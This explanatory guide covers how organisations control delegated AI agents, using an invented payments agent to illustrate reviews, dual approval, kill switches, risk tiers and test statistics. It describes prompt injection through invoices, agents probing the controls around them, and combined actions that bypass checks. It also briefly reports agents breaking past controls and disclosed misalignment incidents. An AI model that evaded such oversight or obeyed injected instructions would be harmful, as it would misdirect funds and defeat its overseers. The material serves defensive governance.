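# Independent review, two-person approval and kill switches for delegated AI agents

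## What delegated AI agents are and what controls them

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions through tools, accounts and other systems. A chatbot can write a letter to a supplier, but an agent can also send it, correct the supplier's record and pay the invoice. Organisations now delegate such work to agents with little supervision. The agent acts in the organisation's name, through accounts the organisation opened for it. Four controls affect how far an organisation can safely delegate: an independent review of the agent's safeguards, a rule that two people approve its riskiest actions, two separate ways to stop it, and a recorded decision by the board to accept the remaining risk.

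In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and a delivery record, and instructs the company's bank to pay. It is allowed to make up to 400 payments a week of up to £10,000 each, and in an ordinary week it pays out about £600,000.

Controlling AI agents became a pressing problem in 2026. In May, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate published as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The most recent version is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), issued in July and modified on 10 September; its opening advice differs from the Australian text only in minor wording. Over the summer, several incidents came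 to light in which agents had got past their controls, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) cites McKinsey figures that put AI adoption at 80% of organisations and AI governance at 10%. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they give only a rough idea of how far governance of agents lags behind their use.

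### How a request becomes an action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent as a large language model (software that produces text in response to text) combined with external tools and data sources, a memory and planning workflows. Engineers call the software that connects these parts the harness. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) prefers that word because it emphasises "the engineered system, not the model alone". It cites security benchmarks on which a good harness can matter as much as the model, so a review of only the model would miss much of the agent.

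When an invoice reaches the payments agent, the harness gathers text for the model: standing instructions, the invoice, the matching purchase order, notes from earlier work and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, part of which may be a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as the payments tool, and gives a supplier, an amount and a bank account. This is only a request, and no money has moved yet. Ordinary software reads it, adds a credential (a password, key or token that lets an agent use an account or service) and passes the instruction to the bank. The bank's reply goes back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

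The organisation can enforce its rules between the request and the action. Before any credential is used, a separate program checks that the supplier is on the approved list, the bank account matches the one on file, and the amount is £10,000 or less. If any check fails, nothing reaches the bank, whatever reasons the model gave. The organisation can also stop the agent at this point. Once the harness no longer forwards requests, or the bank no longer accepts the credential, the model can still produce text but can't pay anyone.

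Help Net Security quotes Gee Rittenhouse, an executive at Amazon's cloud business AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, as saying that "the model is never the control." They want software to judge each tool call separately and refuse anything that no rule permits, an approach engineers call default-deny. AWS sells security products, so Rittenhouse has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The NCSC, which has no such interest, goes a little further. Mascellino reports that it tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework. This suggests that the invented company should also ask its bank to enforce a limit on the account itself.

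Instructions written for the model are weak protection because it receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. A sentence hidden in an invoice can work as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate considers the problem impossible to fix and urges controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

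Checks outside the model have limits too. They work only if every route to the bank runs through them and the agent cannot reach the credential. They also have to run at every request, because the joint guidance warns that a permission checked only once, at start-up, can become outdated. The NCSC adds that agents may find weaknesses in the technical controls around them. External enforcement caps the damage an agent can do, but it does not make the agent's decisions right. A rule can test only the data it receives, so a £9,000 invoice from an approved supplier, with a forged delivery record, would pass every test above.

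### Capability, autonomy and authority

People often call an agent "powerful" without saying whether they mean its capability, its autonomy or its delegated authority. Capability is what the agent could do, given its model, its tools and the credentials it can access. Autonomy is how much it does without anyone watching. Delegated authority is what the organisation permits the agent to do on its behalf, including any limits on those actions.

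An agent's capability, authority and autonomy can each change without the others changing. If the invented company switches to a stronger model, the agent becomes more capable but its authority stays the same. If the finance manager stops reading the daily payment list, the agent gains autonomy but no new capability or authority. Letting the agent pay invoices of up to £20,000 extends its authority, even if the manager keeps reading the list.

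An agent's authority can also be much narrower than the access of the person it works for. The FedScoop commentary *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that an agent acting for a government employee need not inherit everything the employee may do, and that its authority should match the task, the resource and the duration. For example, an accounts clerk may have the right to edit suppliers' bank details, but the payments agent only needs to read them.

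Problems arise when an agent's credentials allow more than the organisation meant to permit. The joint guidance includes a hypothetical case similar to the invented company's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then use that access to alter contracts and approve payments, even though nobody delegated authority for these actions. The attack triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because every entry carries a trusted agent's identity. The case doesn't show how often such attacks happen, but it explains why the agencies insist on least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its task requires.

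An organisation can grant an agent wider authority than anyone notices. The invented limits allow 400 payments of £10,000 in a week, a total of £4 million, which is more than six times the usual £600,000. Adding a weekly ceiling of £800,000 (also invented) would cut that worst case by four-fifths and seldom delay ordinary work.

### The four controls

In an **independent control review**, people who neither built an agent nor gain from its launch examine its controls. The review is meant to catch safeguards that exist only on paper or that worked only in the builders' own tests. The team that wrote the payment rules will tend to test the cases it thought of, while an outsider might ask whether the agent can edit the list of approved suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures (the parts of a system with powerful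 access) and regular tests of whether an agent can bypass its safeguards.

**Dual approval** means that an action goes ahead only if two authorised people each approve it. It guards against one person's bad decision, such as when a tired manager approves a payment without reading it, or a dishonest manager approves one to a supplier in which they have an interest. In the joint guidance, the agencies recommend that a human approve high-impact actions in advance, but they do not ask for a second person. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. For high-stakes actions, they would add agreement among several agents to the human's approval. This is a weaker safeguard than a second person if the agents run on the same model and share its blind spots. In the invented company, the first payment after a supplier changes its bank account is an obvious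 candidate for two human approvals.

A kill switch halts an agent without relying on the agent's cooperation. **Dual kill switches** are two switches that work by separate routes, either of which is enough to halt the agent. If one fails while the agent is doing harm, the other can still stop it. The routes have to be separate because two switches that run on the same server are open to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both. Dual approval and dual kill switches are both forms of dual control, the general term for assigning a critical function to two people or two separate mechanisms. A good stop also leaves a safe state, in which neither the halted agent nor the work it had begun can do further harm. For example, a payment already with the bank may need to be recalled.

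Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that many actors share control of AI agents, so a stop at one point may leave an agent's activity running elsewhere. He also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Two language models coded the incidents, which cover AI in general, so the percentage is weak evidence about agents specifically. His finding on what was missing is more useful here. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while for informational, economic and societal harms the gap was mostly legal or institutional.

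**Board acceptance** deals with residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to operate despite that risk. Without such a decision, a company can end up running a risk that nobody chose, because the project team assumed that finance had weighed it and finance assumed that security had. The joint guidance recommends that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but it does not specify who should make the decision. Before approving a payments agent, a board should also read the guidance's advice to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that moves £600,000 a week does not easily fit that description. A board may still have good reasons to go ahead, but it should know that it is departing from the published view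 of six government agencies, and it should record its reasons.

The team has to build the approval rule and the kill switches along with the agent so that reviewers can test them. After the review, the team fixes any problems, and the board then uses the review to decide whether to launch the agent. Once the agent launches, staff use dual approval in their ordinary work and, ideally, use the kill switches only in drills. The agent should go back to the reviewers if it gets a new model, a new tool or a higher payment limit, and also to the board if the risk has grown. Few organisations will want all four controls on every agent. The choice depends on the agent's autonomy tier, a class of agents subject to the same controls.

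### Who does what

Larger organisations usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups, which auditors call the three lines. The people who run a system are responsible for its risks and operate its controls daily. In the invented company, these are the accounts payable team and the engineers who maintain the agent. A separate risk or security function sets standards, challenges the operating team's judgement and checks whether the limits hold. Internal audit examines the work of both groups and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee. It should not design or run anything it will later audit.

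This division can fail when people try to help. If security staff write the payment rules because nobody in accounts payable knows how, they become operators, and someone else has to challenge those rules.

The NCSC wants organisations to answer five questions about responsibility before an agent goes live, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC leaves the answers to each organisation. The invented company might answer them as follows.

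| Question | The invented company's answer |
|---|---|
| Who owns the agent? | The head of accounts payable |
| Who approves its access? | The finance director, after a challenge from the security team |
| Who monitors its behaviour? | Accounts payable every day, with separate monitoring by the security team |
| Who reviews incidents? | The risk team, whose findings internal audit can examine |
| Who can stop it? | Named staff in both accounts payable and security |

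A company that buys its agent from a supplier still has these duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) assigns model developers responsibility for assessing general risks and defending against prompt injection. It assigns deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, responsibility for sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), least-privilege access, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. The Forum is an industry body of model developers, who have an interest in how these responsibilities are divided. Still, the invented company opened the bank account and issued the credential, and no developer can withdraw either on its behalf.

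Internal auditors also need records they can trust. The joint guidance describes a payment error caused by a chain of agents, each with a limited part in the decision, where fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent went wrong. The agencies advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends recording the decision, the version of the policy in force, the relevant inputs and any human approval for each permission the system grants. An auditor could use these records to trace a disputed payment without relying on the agent's own account.

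## Deciding which agents need the strictest controls

Staff assign each agent to an autonomy tier by listing the organisation's agents, recording each one's delegated authority and scoring the harm it could do. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, estimates that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification and decide autonomy case by case. He heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and his estimate is an informed guess based on conversations and unnamed surveys.

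### Listing the agents and their authority

The list should cover agents that staff set up for themselves and agents that arrive inside purchased software, as well as official projects. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, warns of "agent sprawl", the uncontrolled spread of agents without central management. Credentials are a good place to start looking for agents, because an agent needs one for almost any account it uses. Each agent on the list needs a named owner. If nobody claims an agent, the organisation should withdraw the agent's credentials until somebody does.

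The owner then writes down the agent's delegated authority. This record describes the agent's action-space, IMDA's term for the actions that tools and permissions allow, by stating which systems the agent can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. It describes the agent's autonomy by stating whether the agent follows a fixed procedure or uses its own judgement, and when a person steps in. The record also needs limits on amount and speed, a list of forbidden actions, and the name of whoever may change any of this.

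Reavis calls a policy meaningless if it restricts an agent to development systems but the agent's credentials also give access to live ones. The record should therefore name the mechanism that enforces each limit. If nothing enforces a limit, whoever scores the agent should assume the limit does not exist.

The payments agent in the invented example needs a new record because the company has expanded its role. It now makes 2,000 payments a working day to suppliers across Europe, averaging €1,500 each, or about €3 million a day. It can also change suppliers' bank details, which it could previously only read. The limits below replace the earlier ones, which were in pounds. Like the payment figures, they are invented.

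| Authority (invented) | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery records | No changes | A read-only credential |
| Pay approved suppliers | €10,000 a payment, 20 payments a minute | A checking program outside the model |
| Change suppliers' bank details | None | Nothing |
| Create other agents | Forbidden | The harness offers no tool for it |
| Change its own limits or logs | Forbidden | Its credentials do not open those systems |

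The finance director alone may change this record. Invoices above €10,000 go to accounts payable staff.

### Scoring the harm an agent could do

Six questions cover most of what matters. The invented company answers each with low, medium or high.

| Question | The payments agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm could one action do? | One change of bank details could divert every later payment to that supplier | High |
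| Can staff undo it? | They can correct the record but may not recover the money | High |
| How fast does the agent act? | One payment every three seconds at its top rate | High |
| Who would the harm reach? | Suppliers as well as the company | Medium |
| What sensitive data can it reach? | Suppliers' bank details and prices | Medium |
| Can it create other agents? | No | Low |

The payment limit of €10,000 is the wrong answer to the first question. If a supplier sends invoices worth €40,000 a month (also an invented figure), one wrong bank account could divert the full amount without any payment exceeding the limit. How much the company could lose before someone stops the agent is a separate calculation.

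The second question is about an action's consequences, which can outlast the action itself. Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, suggests checking whether an action can be reversed automatically, how long that remains possible, and whether outsiders can see the action. IMDA adds that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

Speed matters because people may not notice a wrong action in time to prevent it. At its top rate, the payments agent could process a normal day's 2,000 payments in 100 minutes. On the fourth question, Bahidika suggests counting the third parties affected and considering the organisation's exposure to regulators. Access to sensitive data is riskier if the agent has a lasting memory, because it can then store the data across sessions, as IMDA points out. The last question matters because stopping an agent does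 not stop the agents to which it has already handed work, as Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* explains.

These questions mostly measure how bad a failure would be. IMDA also lists factors that make failure more likely, including a complex task, high autonomy, exposure to outside systems, and a supplier that reveals little about its product. The payments agent reads documents written by outsiders, which exposes it to prompt injection. Organisations rarely have good evidence about how often a new agent will fail, so they should not move a dangerous agent down a tier because failure seems unlikely. They may still move a borderline agent up a tier if failure seems likely.

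The invented company has three tiers. Agents in the basic tier keep logs, which their owners check periodically. In the standard tier, a person also approves selected actions and the company tests a kill switch. The strict tier has all four controls. An agent belongs in the strict tier if it scores high on both of the first two questions, or on any three. It belongs in the basic tier only if every score is low. The company does not average the scores, because a low score on data does not reduce the size of a lost payment. The payments agent goes in the strict tier.

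IMDA describes a similar method at Dayos, an automation firm based in Singapore, which scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The firm's agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the platform behind the agent, and the case study gives cost savings but no error rates. The firm's decision to treat access requests as fully reversible also looks doubtful, because withdrawing someone's access does not retrieve the files they copied while they had it.

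### What the published schemes measure

The published schemes use similar words for different measurements, so an agent's level on one scale says little about its level on another.

The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity released a risk-management profile for AI agents in February 2026. The profile's levels run from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). For agents at L4 and L5, the profile calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions.

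Reavis also numbers his levels from 0 to 5, but he defines them mainly by what people approve. At Level 1 a person approves every action, and at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan. At Level 3 the agent acts alone within set boundaries, such as approving expenses up to $1,000, and refers anything outside them to a person. At Level 4 people watch for anomalies and intervene. Level 5 agents set their own goals, and Reavis does not consider them fit for business use today. He offers the levels as a sketch for discussion rather than a standard.

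IMDA asks organisations to weigh impact against likelihood, using factors such as those in the scoring above. It does not assign agents a numbered level.

| Scheme | What it measures | Levels | What it adds to a tiering decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley profile | How much control the user keeps | L0 to L5 | Extra controls for the two highest levels |
| Cloud Security Alliance (Reavis) | What people approve, and when | 0 to 5 | Who should authorise each level |
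| IMDA | Severity and likelihood of harm | None | The factors to score |

The payments agent acts alone up to €10,000 and refers larger invoices to staff, which puts it at Level 3 on Reavis's scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The same agent fits the fourth of these levels, where an agent turns to a person only in specified risky situations. If one manager reports "level three" and another "level four", the board may think they disagree about the agent when they are only using different scales.

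The difference can also affect who makes the decision. Reavis suggests a formal review board for Level 3 and reserves executive authorisation and documented risk acceptance for Level 4. If the company relied on the level alone, an agent paying out €3 million a day could start work without either. Reavis himself writes that autonomy alone does not determine risk, and he suggests limits on amounts and vendors for Level 3 agents that handle money. He asks whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions, but leaves the answer to each organisation. The Alliance has a separate risk score that combines autonomy with the system's criticality, its permissions and how far damage could spread.

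IMDA's factors are the most useful of the three for assigning tiers because they deal with harm directly, while the other two scales are better for describing supervision. Agreement among such scales is weaker evidence than it looks, because several share a source. IMDA cites Feng and colleagues for its account of human involvement, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents built in-house, adopts their five levels. Buyers should ask what any autonomy rating is based on, since *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A rating based on these benchmarks may reflect an agent's skill more than its supervision.

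The Stanford Law School commentary criticises the Berkeley profile for assuming that an organisation can fix an agent's scope in advance. Agents select tools and delegate tasks as they work, so the commentary calls for checking every action against approved boundaries. Its author is promoting a rival catalogue of controls, but the criticism applies to any scheme that classifies only whole agents, so individual actions need tiers too.

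### How low-tier actions add up

Bahidika proposes sorting individual actions into four tiers by stakes and reversibility. The agent takes Tier 1 actions freely and logs them. It may also take Tier 2 actions, but it notifies a person who has time to revoke them. Tier 3 actions need a person's approval first. Tier 4 actions are prohibited unless several parties authorise them. In Bahidika's examples from finance, reading an account balance is Tier 1, paying a scheduled bill is Tier 2, a transfer above a threshold is Tier 3 and a contract with a counterparty is Tier 4.

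Most of the payments agent's work would therefore fall in Tier 2. But at 20 payments a minute, nobody could read each notice in time to revoke the payment, so in practice Tier 2 would provide no more control than Tier 1.

Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, which Bahidika calls tier laundering. For example, changing a supplier's bank details is a reversible edit to an internal record, and paying an approved invoice is routine. But if the new details are wrong, the two actions together send the company's money to a stranger. The usual check would not catch the error because it compares the payment with the account on file, which the agent has just changed. Giving the agent one extra permission therefore weakened a safeguard that the company had not changed.

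Repetition has a similar effect. An overpayment of €5 is too small for anyone to chase, but the same error on 2,000 payments in a day costs €10,000. So the company should ask its first scoring question twice, once about a single action and once about a full day's actions.

One remedy is an action budget, a cap on the total an agent may spend or change before someone renews its authority. Bahidika also outlines a program that keeps running totals and watches recent actions for known combinations. It gives the next action the highest of three tiers:

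*effective tier = max(the action's own tier, the tier of any matching combination, Tier 3 if a running total is over its limit)*

In the invented company, a payment made soon after a change to that supplier's bank details would match a known combination and move from Tier 2 to Tier 3, which would require a person's approval. Bahidika did not test the program, which can recognise only combinations that somebody has listed. A budget works without such a list, but it takes effect only after the total has built up.

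Taking away the agent's power to change bank details would be simpler and would remove this combination. The agent would still belong in the strict tier, since a full day's payments come to €3 million. Giving the power to a second agent would help less, because both agents might act on the same false invoice. Agents that pass work to each other should therefore get a joint score as well as separate ones. The Berkeley profile, according to PPC Land, likewise treats a single agent's risk as more than the sum of its functions.

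### A trial on 177 past incidents

Bahidika also tried the tiers on real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The April 2026 version held 1,449 incidents. Annotators using a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had agreed on classifications for 214 of them, and 177 of those had usable labels for both autonomy and harm. Bahidika converted each pair of labels into a tier by a fixed rule, which put 121 incidents (68%) in Tier 1, nine in Tier 2, six in Tier 3 and 41 (23%) in Tier 4.

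Tier 4 comprised the 41 incidents in which tangible harm occurred. In 26 of them the system had medium or high autonomy, and Bahidika argues that a ban or a requirement for multi-party authorisation would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in those cases. Pairs of annotators agreed moderately to substantially on the resulting tiers, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.58 to 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

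The trial is much weaker evidence for tiering than it appears from these numbers. The rule put every incident with tangible harm in Tier 4, so the 23% is simply the share of incidents in which such harm occurred. But a company has to choose a tier before it knows the outcome. The rule also used autonomy in place of reversibility, so the trial did not test the framework as proposed. The rule puts the 15 harmful incidents with low autonomy in Tier 4, but Bahidika later puts them in Tier 2. The incidents involve AI of all kinds, and many may not involve agents. Bahidika also worked alone and assumed perfect enforcement with no false alarms.

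Close human involvement did not prevent tangible harm in those 15 incidents, which suggests that a low autonomy level should not be enough to put an agent in the basic tier.

### When to decide again

An agent's tier reflects the agent as it was when it was scored, so the organisation should reconsider the tier when the agent gets a new tool, a higher limit or a new model. A new tool can combine with the existing tools in ways nobody has scored. A higher limit directly raises the possible harm. A new model may make failure more or less likely even if all six answers stay the same, so results from the old model become weak evidence. Where a supplier chooses the model, the contract should require notice before the model changes. The organisation should also rescore an agent when it gains access to new data, starts exchanging work with another agent, or loses some of its human supervision.

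The payments agent shows how an organisation can miss such a change. Its limit on a single payment stayed at 10,000, but the currency changed from pounds to euros. A manager who watched only that number would have overlooked the far larger volume and the agent's new power over bank details.

Small changes can add up, just as small actions can. Ten successive 10% increases would raise a limit to about 2.6 times its original value, though each might look too minor to discuss. In its May 2026 version, IMDA added advice on managing changes, partly because small changes can have outsized effects in complex systems. The owner should compare each proposal with the agent as it was at the last full decision, rather than with last month's settings.

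Some risks change without anyone altering the agent, so the organisation also needs scheduled reviews. Reavis suggests that yearly reviews may be enough at Level 1, while Level 4 may need weekly ones. He also raises the possibility of automatically lowering an agent's autonomy when something looks wrong, for example from Level 3 to Level 1, where a person approves every action. The payments agent could not then keep up its normal pace, because approving 2,000 payments at one minute each would take more than 33 hours of staff time. The company would therefore need to decide in advance which suppliers to pay first.

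## Carrying out an independent control review

The payments agent is in the strict tier, so people who neither built it nor gain from its launch must review its controls. Whoever they are and however the company judges their independence, the reviewers set the scope and the version under review, obtain evidence, test the controls, grade the findings, report them, and check the repairs, in that order.

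Reviewers check whether each control is well designed, meaning that it would prevent the harm if it worked exactly as intended, and whether it worked in tests. A control can pass one check and fail the other. The program that compares each payment's bank account with the one on file could work every time and still give little protection, because the agent can change the account on file. A read-only credential is a sound design, but it fails if an engineer has granted editing rights by mistake. A wrong setting only needs correcting, while a bad design needs a different control.

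### Fixing the scope and the version

The review should cover every system that the agent can access with its credentials, whichever department runs it. In the invented company, the engineers might offer the harness and the checking program for review but leave out the accounting system, which another team maintains. But that system holds the bank details that the agent can change. If reviewers have to exclude something, such as the bank's own software, their report should list it so that no reader assumes they tested it.

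The reviewers then list what they are reviewing: the model and its version, the standing instructions, the tools, the harness, the checking program, the credentials, the limits and any notes the agent keeps from earlier work. They can also record a fingerprint of each file the company holds, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. They can't fingerprint a model that runs on a supplier's computers, because the company has only the version name the supplier gives it, but they can run the same test invoices through the model at the start and end of the review. A marked difference in the replies suggests that the supplier changed something, although replies vary somewhat even when nothing has changed.

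Engineers should not change the agent during the review. If an urgent repair is needed, the reviewers record it and repeat every test it could affect. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is a useful model for such records. It requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to tell when each material change to their trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was.

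### Obtaining evidence

An engineer's statement that the agent can only read purchase orders is weak evidence. A design document shows only how the agent was meant to work. If reviewers export the agent's permissions from the accounting system themselves, they can see what it is currently allowed to do. They can then test whether the system enforces those permissions by trying to edit an order using the agent's account. Reviewers should require stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater.

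Reviewers also need to know whether the logs are complete. They can compare them with bank statements, which the agent doesn't produce. If the bank shows 2,003 payments on a day when the log shows 2,000, three payments reached the bank without being logged. Reviewers should also check whether anyone can edit old entries. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for training its own models recommend keeping transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, which allows no later changes. The same storage would suit a payments log.

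Evidence is often hardest to get from suppliers. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 30 prominent agents up to 31 December 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as guardrails, sandboxing, third-party tests and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from the developer's internal safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card, a formal safety and evaluation document, that covered the agent as well as the model inside it.

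Business platforms, where a company might well look for a payments agent, had the most gaps, with 69 of 104 safety entries empty. Certificates for general security standards were more common, but they don't show whether an agent pays the right account. One platform, HubSpot's Breeze, had undergone a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but its public documents didn't include the method or results. Breeze was also one of four agents that act autonomously without any documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

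These figures measure disclosure, so an agent with little public documentation may still be safe. Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents, and an empty entry means only that they found no public information. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A customer can ask the supplier for unpublished information, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier refuses, the reviewers should test the feature themselves or report that it is untested.

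A supplier may answer such a request with test results for the underlying model alone. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer criticises developers who disclose little else. The invented company itself chose the payments agent's tools and limits, so no supplier could have tested the same combination.

No successor to the 2025 Index seems to have appeared yet, but at least one large developer has since begun to disclose more. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting unintended behavior by its models and described six such incidents for the first time, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Such reports can help reviewers choose what to test, but they don't give a failure rate because they omit the number of tasks that went well.

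### Testing the controls

The reviewers do most of their testing on a copy of the system that cannot reach the real bank. The European Commission requires trading firms to do much of their testing in an environment separate from the live one. A firm may use a vendor's test environment but remains fully responsible for the testing. Before relying on a copy, reviewers should compare its fingerprints and settings with those of the live system. They should also use the bank's own test service if it has one, since a stand-in written by the company's engineers would repeat any mistakes in the engineers' understanding of how the bank's systems behave.

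Reviewers compare the permissions they exported with the record of the agent's delegated authority, looking for both extra and missing permissions. An extra permission means that the agent can do something nobody agreed to. A missing one often means that the record is out of date, or that the agent does the work through another account that the reviewers haven't found yet. In the invented review, the record gives the agent read-only access to purchase orders, but its credential also lets it edit them, so it could change an order to match a false invoice.

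**Replaying logged actions.** The reviewers run old payment requests from the log through the checking program again. Ordinary software should make the same decision each time, so any difference needs an explanation. In the invented review, they replay 6,000 requests, three days' work for the agent, and the program rejects 12 payments that originally went through. All 12 date from one afternoon when an engineer had switched off the account check to install an update. A test on the day of the review would have missed this because the check was working again by then.

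Reviewers can also give the agent old invoices and check whether it makes the same decisions. Some variation is normal, so one correct answer proves little. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish the ability to succeed under given conditions from reliability, which means succeeding consistently across repeated trials. An agent that handles a difficult invoice correctly 95% of the time has a 77% chance of getting it right five times in a row. Reviewers should therefore run the difficult cases repeatedly and report every result.

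The reviewers test whether the controls block forbidden requests. They try to pay €10,000.01, pay a supplier who is not on the approved list, use a bank account that differs from the one on file, and send a 21st payment within a minute. They ask the agent to make each request and also submit it directly to the checking program. If the agent declines to pay €10,000.01, the request never reaches the program and the limit remains untested. A control passes fully only if it blocks the request, the attempt is logged, and an alert reaches someone who can act on it.

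An on-duty staff member, rather than the engineer who built the kill switch, stops the agent while the reviewers watch. The reviewers then check the bank's records for any payment that left afterwards. One observation can't replace regular stop drills, but it can show that the people on the rota lack the access or knowledge to use the switch.

By the time of the hypothetical review, the company has added a rule that two people must approve the first payment to a changed bank account. The reviewers' results follow.

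| Control (invented results) | Is the design sound? | Did it work in tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to orders | Yes, the agent has no need to edit them | No, its credential also allowed edits |
| €10,000 limit on each payment | Partly, it does not cap the total | Yes, the program rejected all 40 larger requests |
| Account must match the one on file | No, the agent can change the file | Yes on the day, but it was off for one earlier afternoon |
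| Two people approve the first payment to a changed account | Yes | No, in 2 of 25 cases both approvals came from one login |
| Staff can stop the agent | Yes | Partly, one of the three people on duty could not log in |

A single pass or fail for each row would not show what the company has to do. For example, the limit on each payment works, but the company still needs a cap on the total.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

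If the reviewers draw 300 invoices at random and the agent handles all of them correctly, its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a sample of that size can easily miss a rare fault.

If the agent fails on a proportion *p* of invoices, the chance that one random test comes out clean is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, reviewers treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the solution to this equation:

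*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small values of *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 1%. As a check, 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049, just under 5%.

For the invented agent, 1% means 20 of its 2,000 daily payments, or €30,000 a day at the average of €1,500.

| Clean tests | The failure rate could still be about | Payments a day (of 2,000) |
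|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, so the agent may well do better. But if the board will tolerate no more than one wrong payment a day, 300 tests are too few to show that the agent meets that standard. The reviewers would need about 6,000 tests without an error, which is practical if software can check the answers but slow if an accountant has to judge each one.

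If one of the 300 tests fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 32 payments a day. The team can't fix the fault, rerun the failed test and then claim 300 clean results. The repaired agent needs a fresh sample because it is a new version and its builders now know the failed test better than any other.

This kind of sampling works well for testing the model's judgement, which varies, but poorly for testing a fixed rule. If the checking program is supposed to reject any request above €10,000, requests for €9,999.99, €10,000 and €10,000.01 will test the limit better than 300 ordinary invoices would, because few of those will be near it.

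### Why the tests may not be representative

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work and are independent of one another, and either assumption can fail without anyone noticing.

Dangerous actions are often rare. Suppose that 10 of every 2,000 actions (an invented figure) are changes to bank details. A random sample of 300 would contain one or two of them on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. A clean result from such a sample would apply almost entirely to routine payments. Reviewers should sample the rare, dangerous actions separately and calculate a separate limit for them.

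Test cases can also be too similar. If someone produces 300 invoices by changing the amounts on ten templates, the sample size for any fault that depends on layout is only ten, and the agent could still fail on about a quarter of the layouts it will meet. Reid and colleagues also note that language models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording and tend to lose track of a task over longer contexts. A sample of short, tidy invoices would miss both problems, so the reviewers should include badly scanned documents, several languages and disputes that run through many emails.

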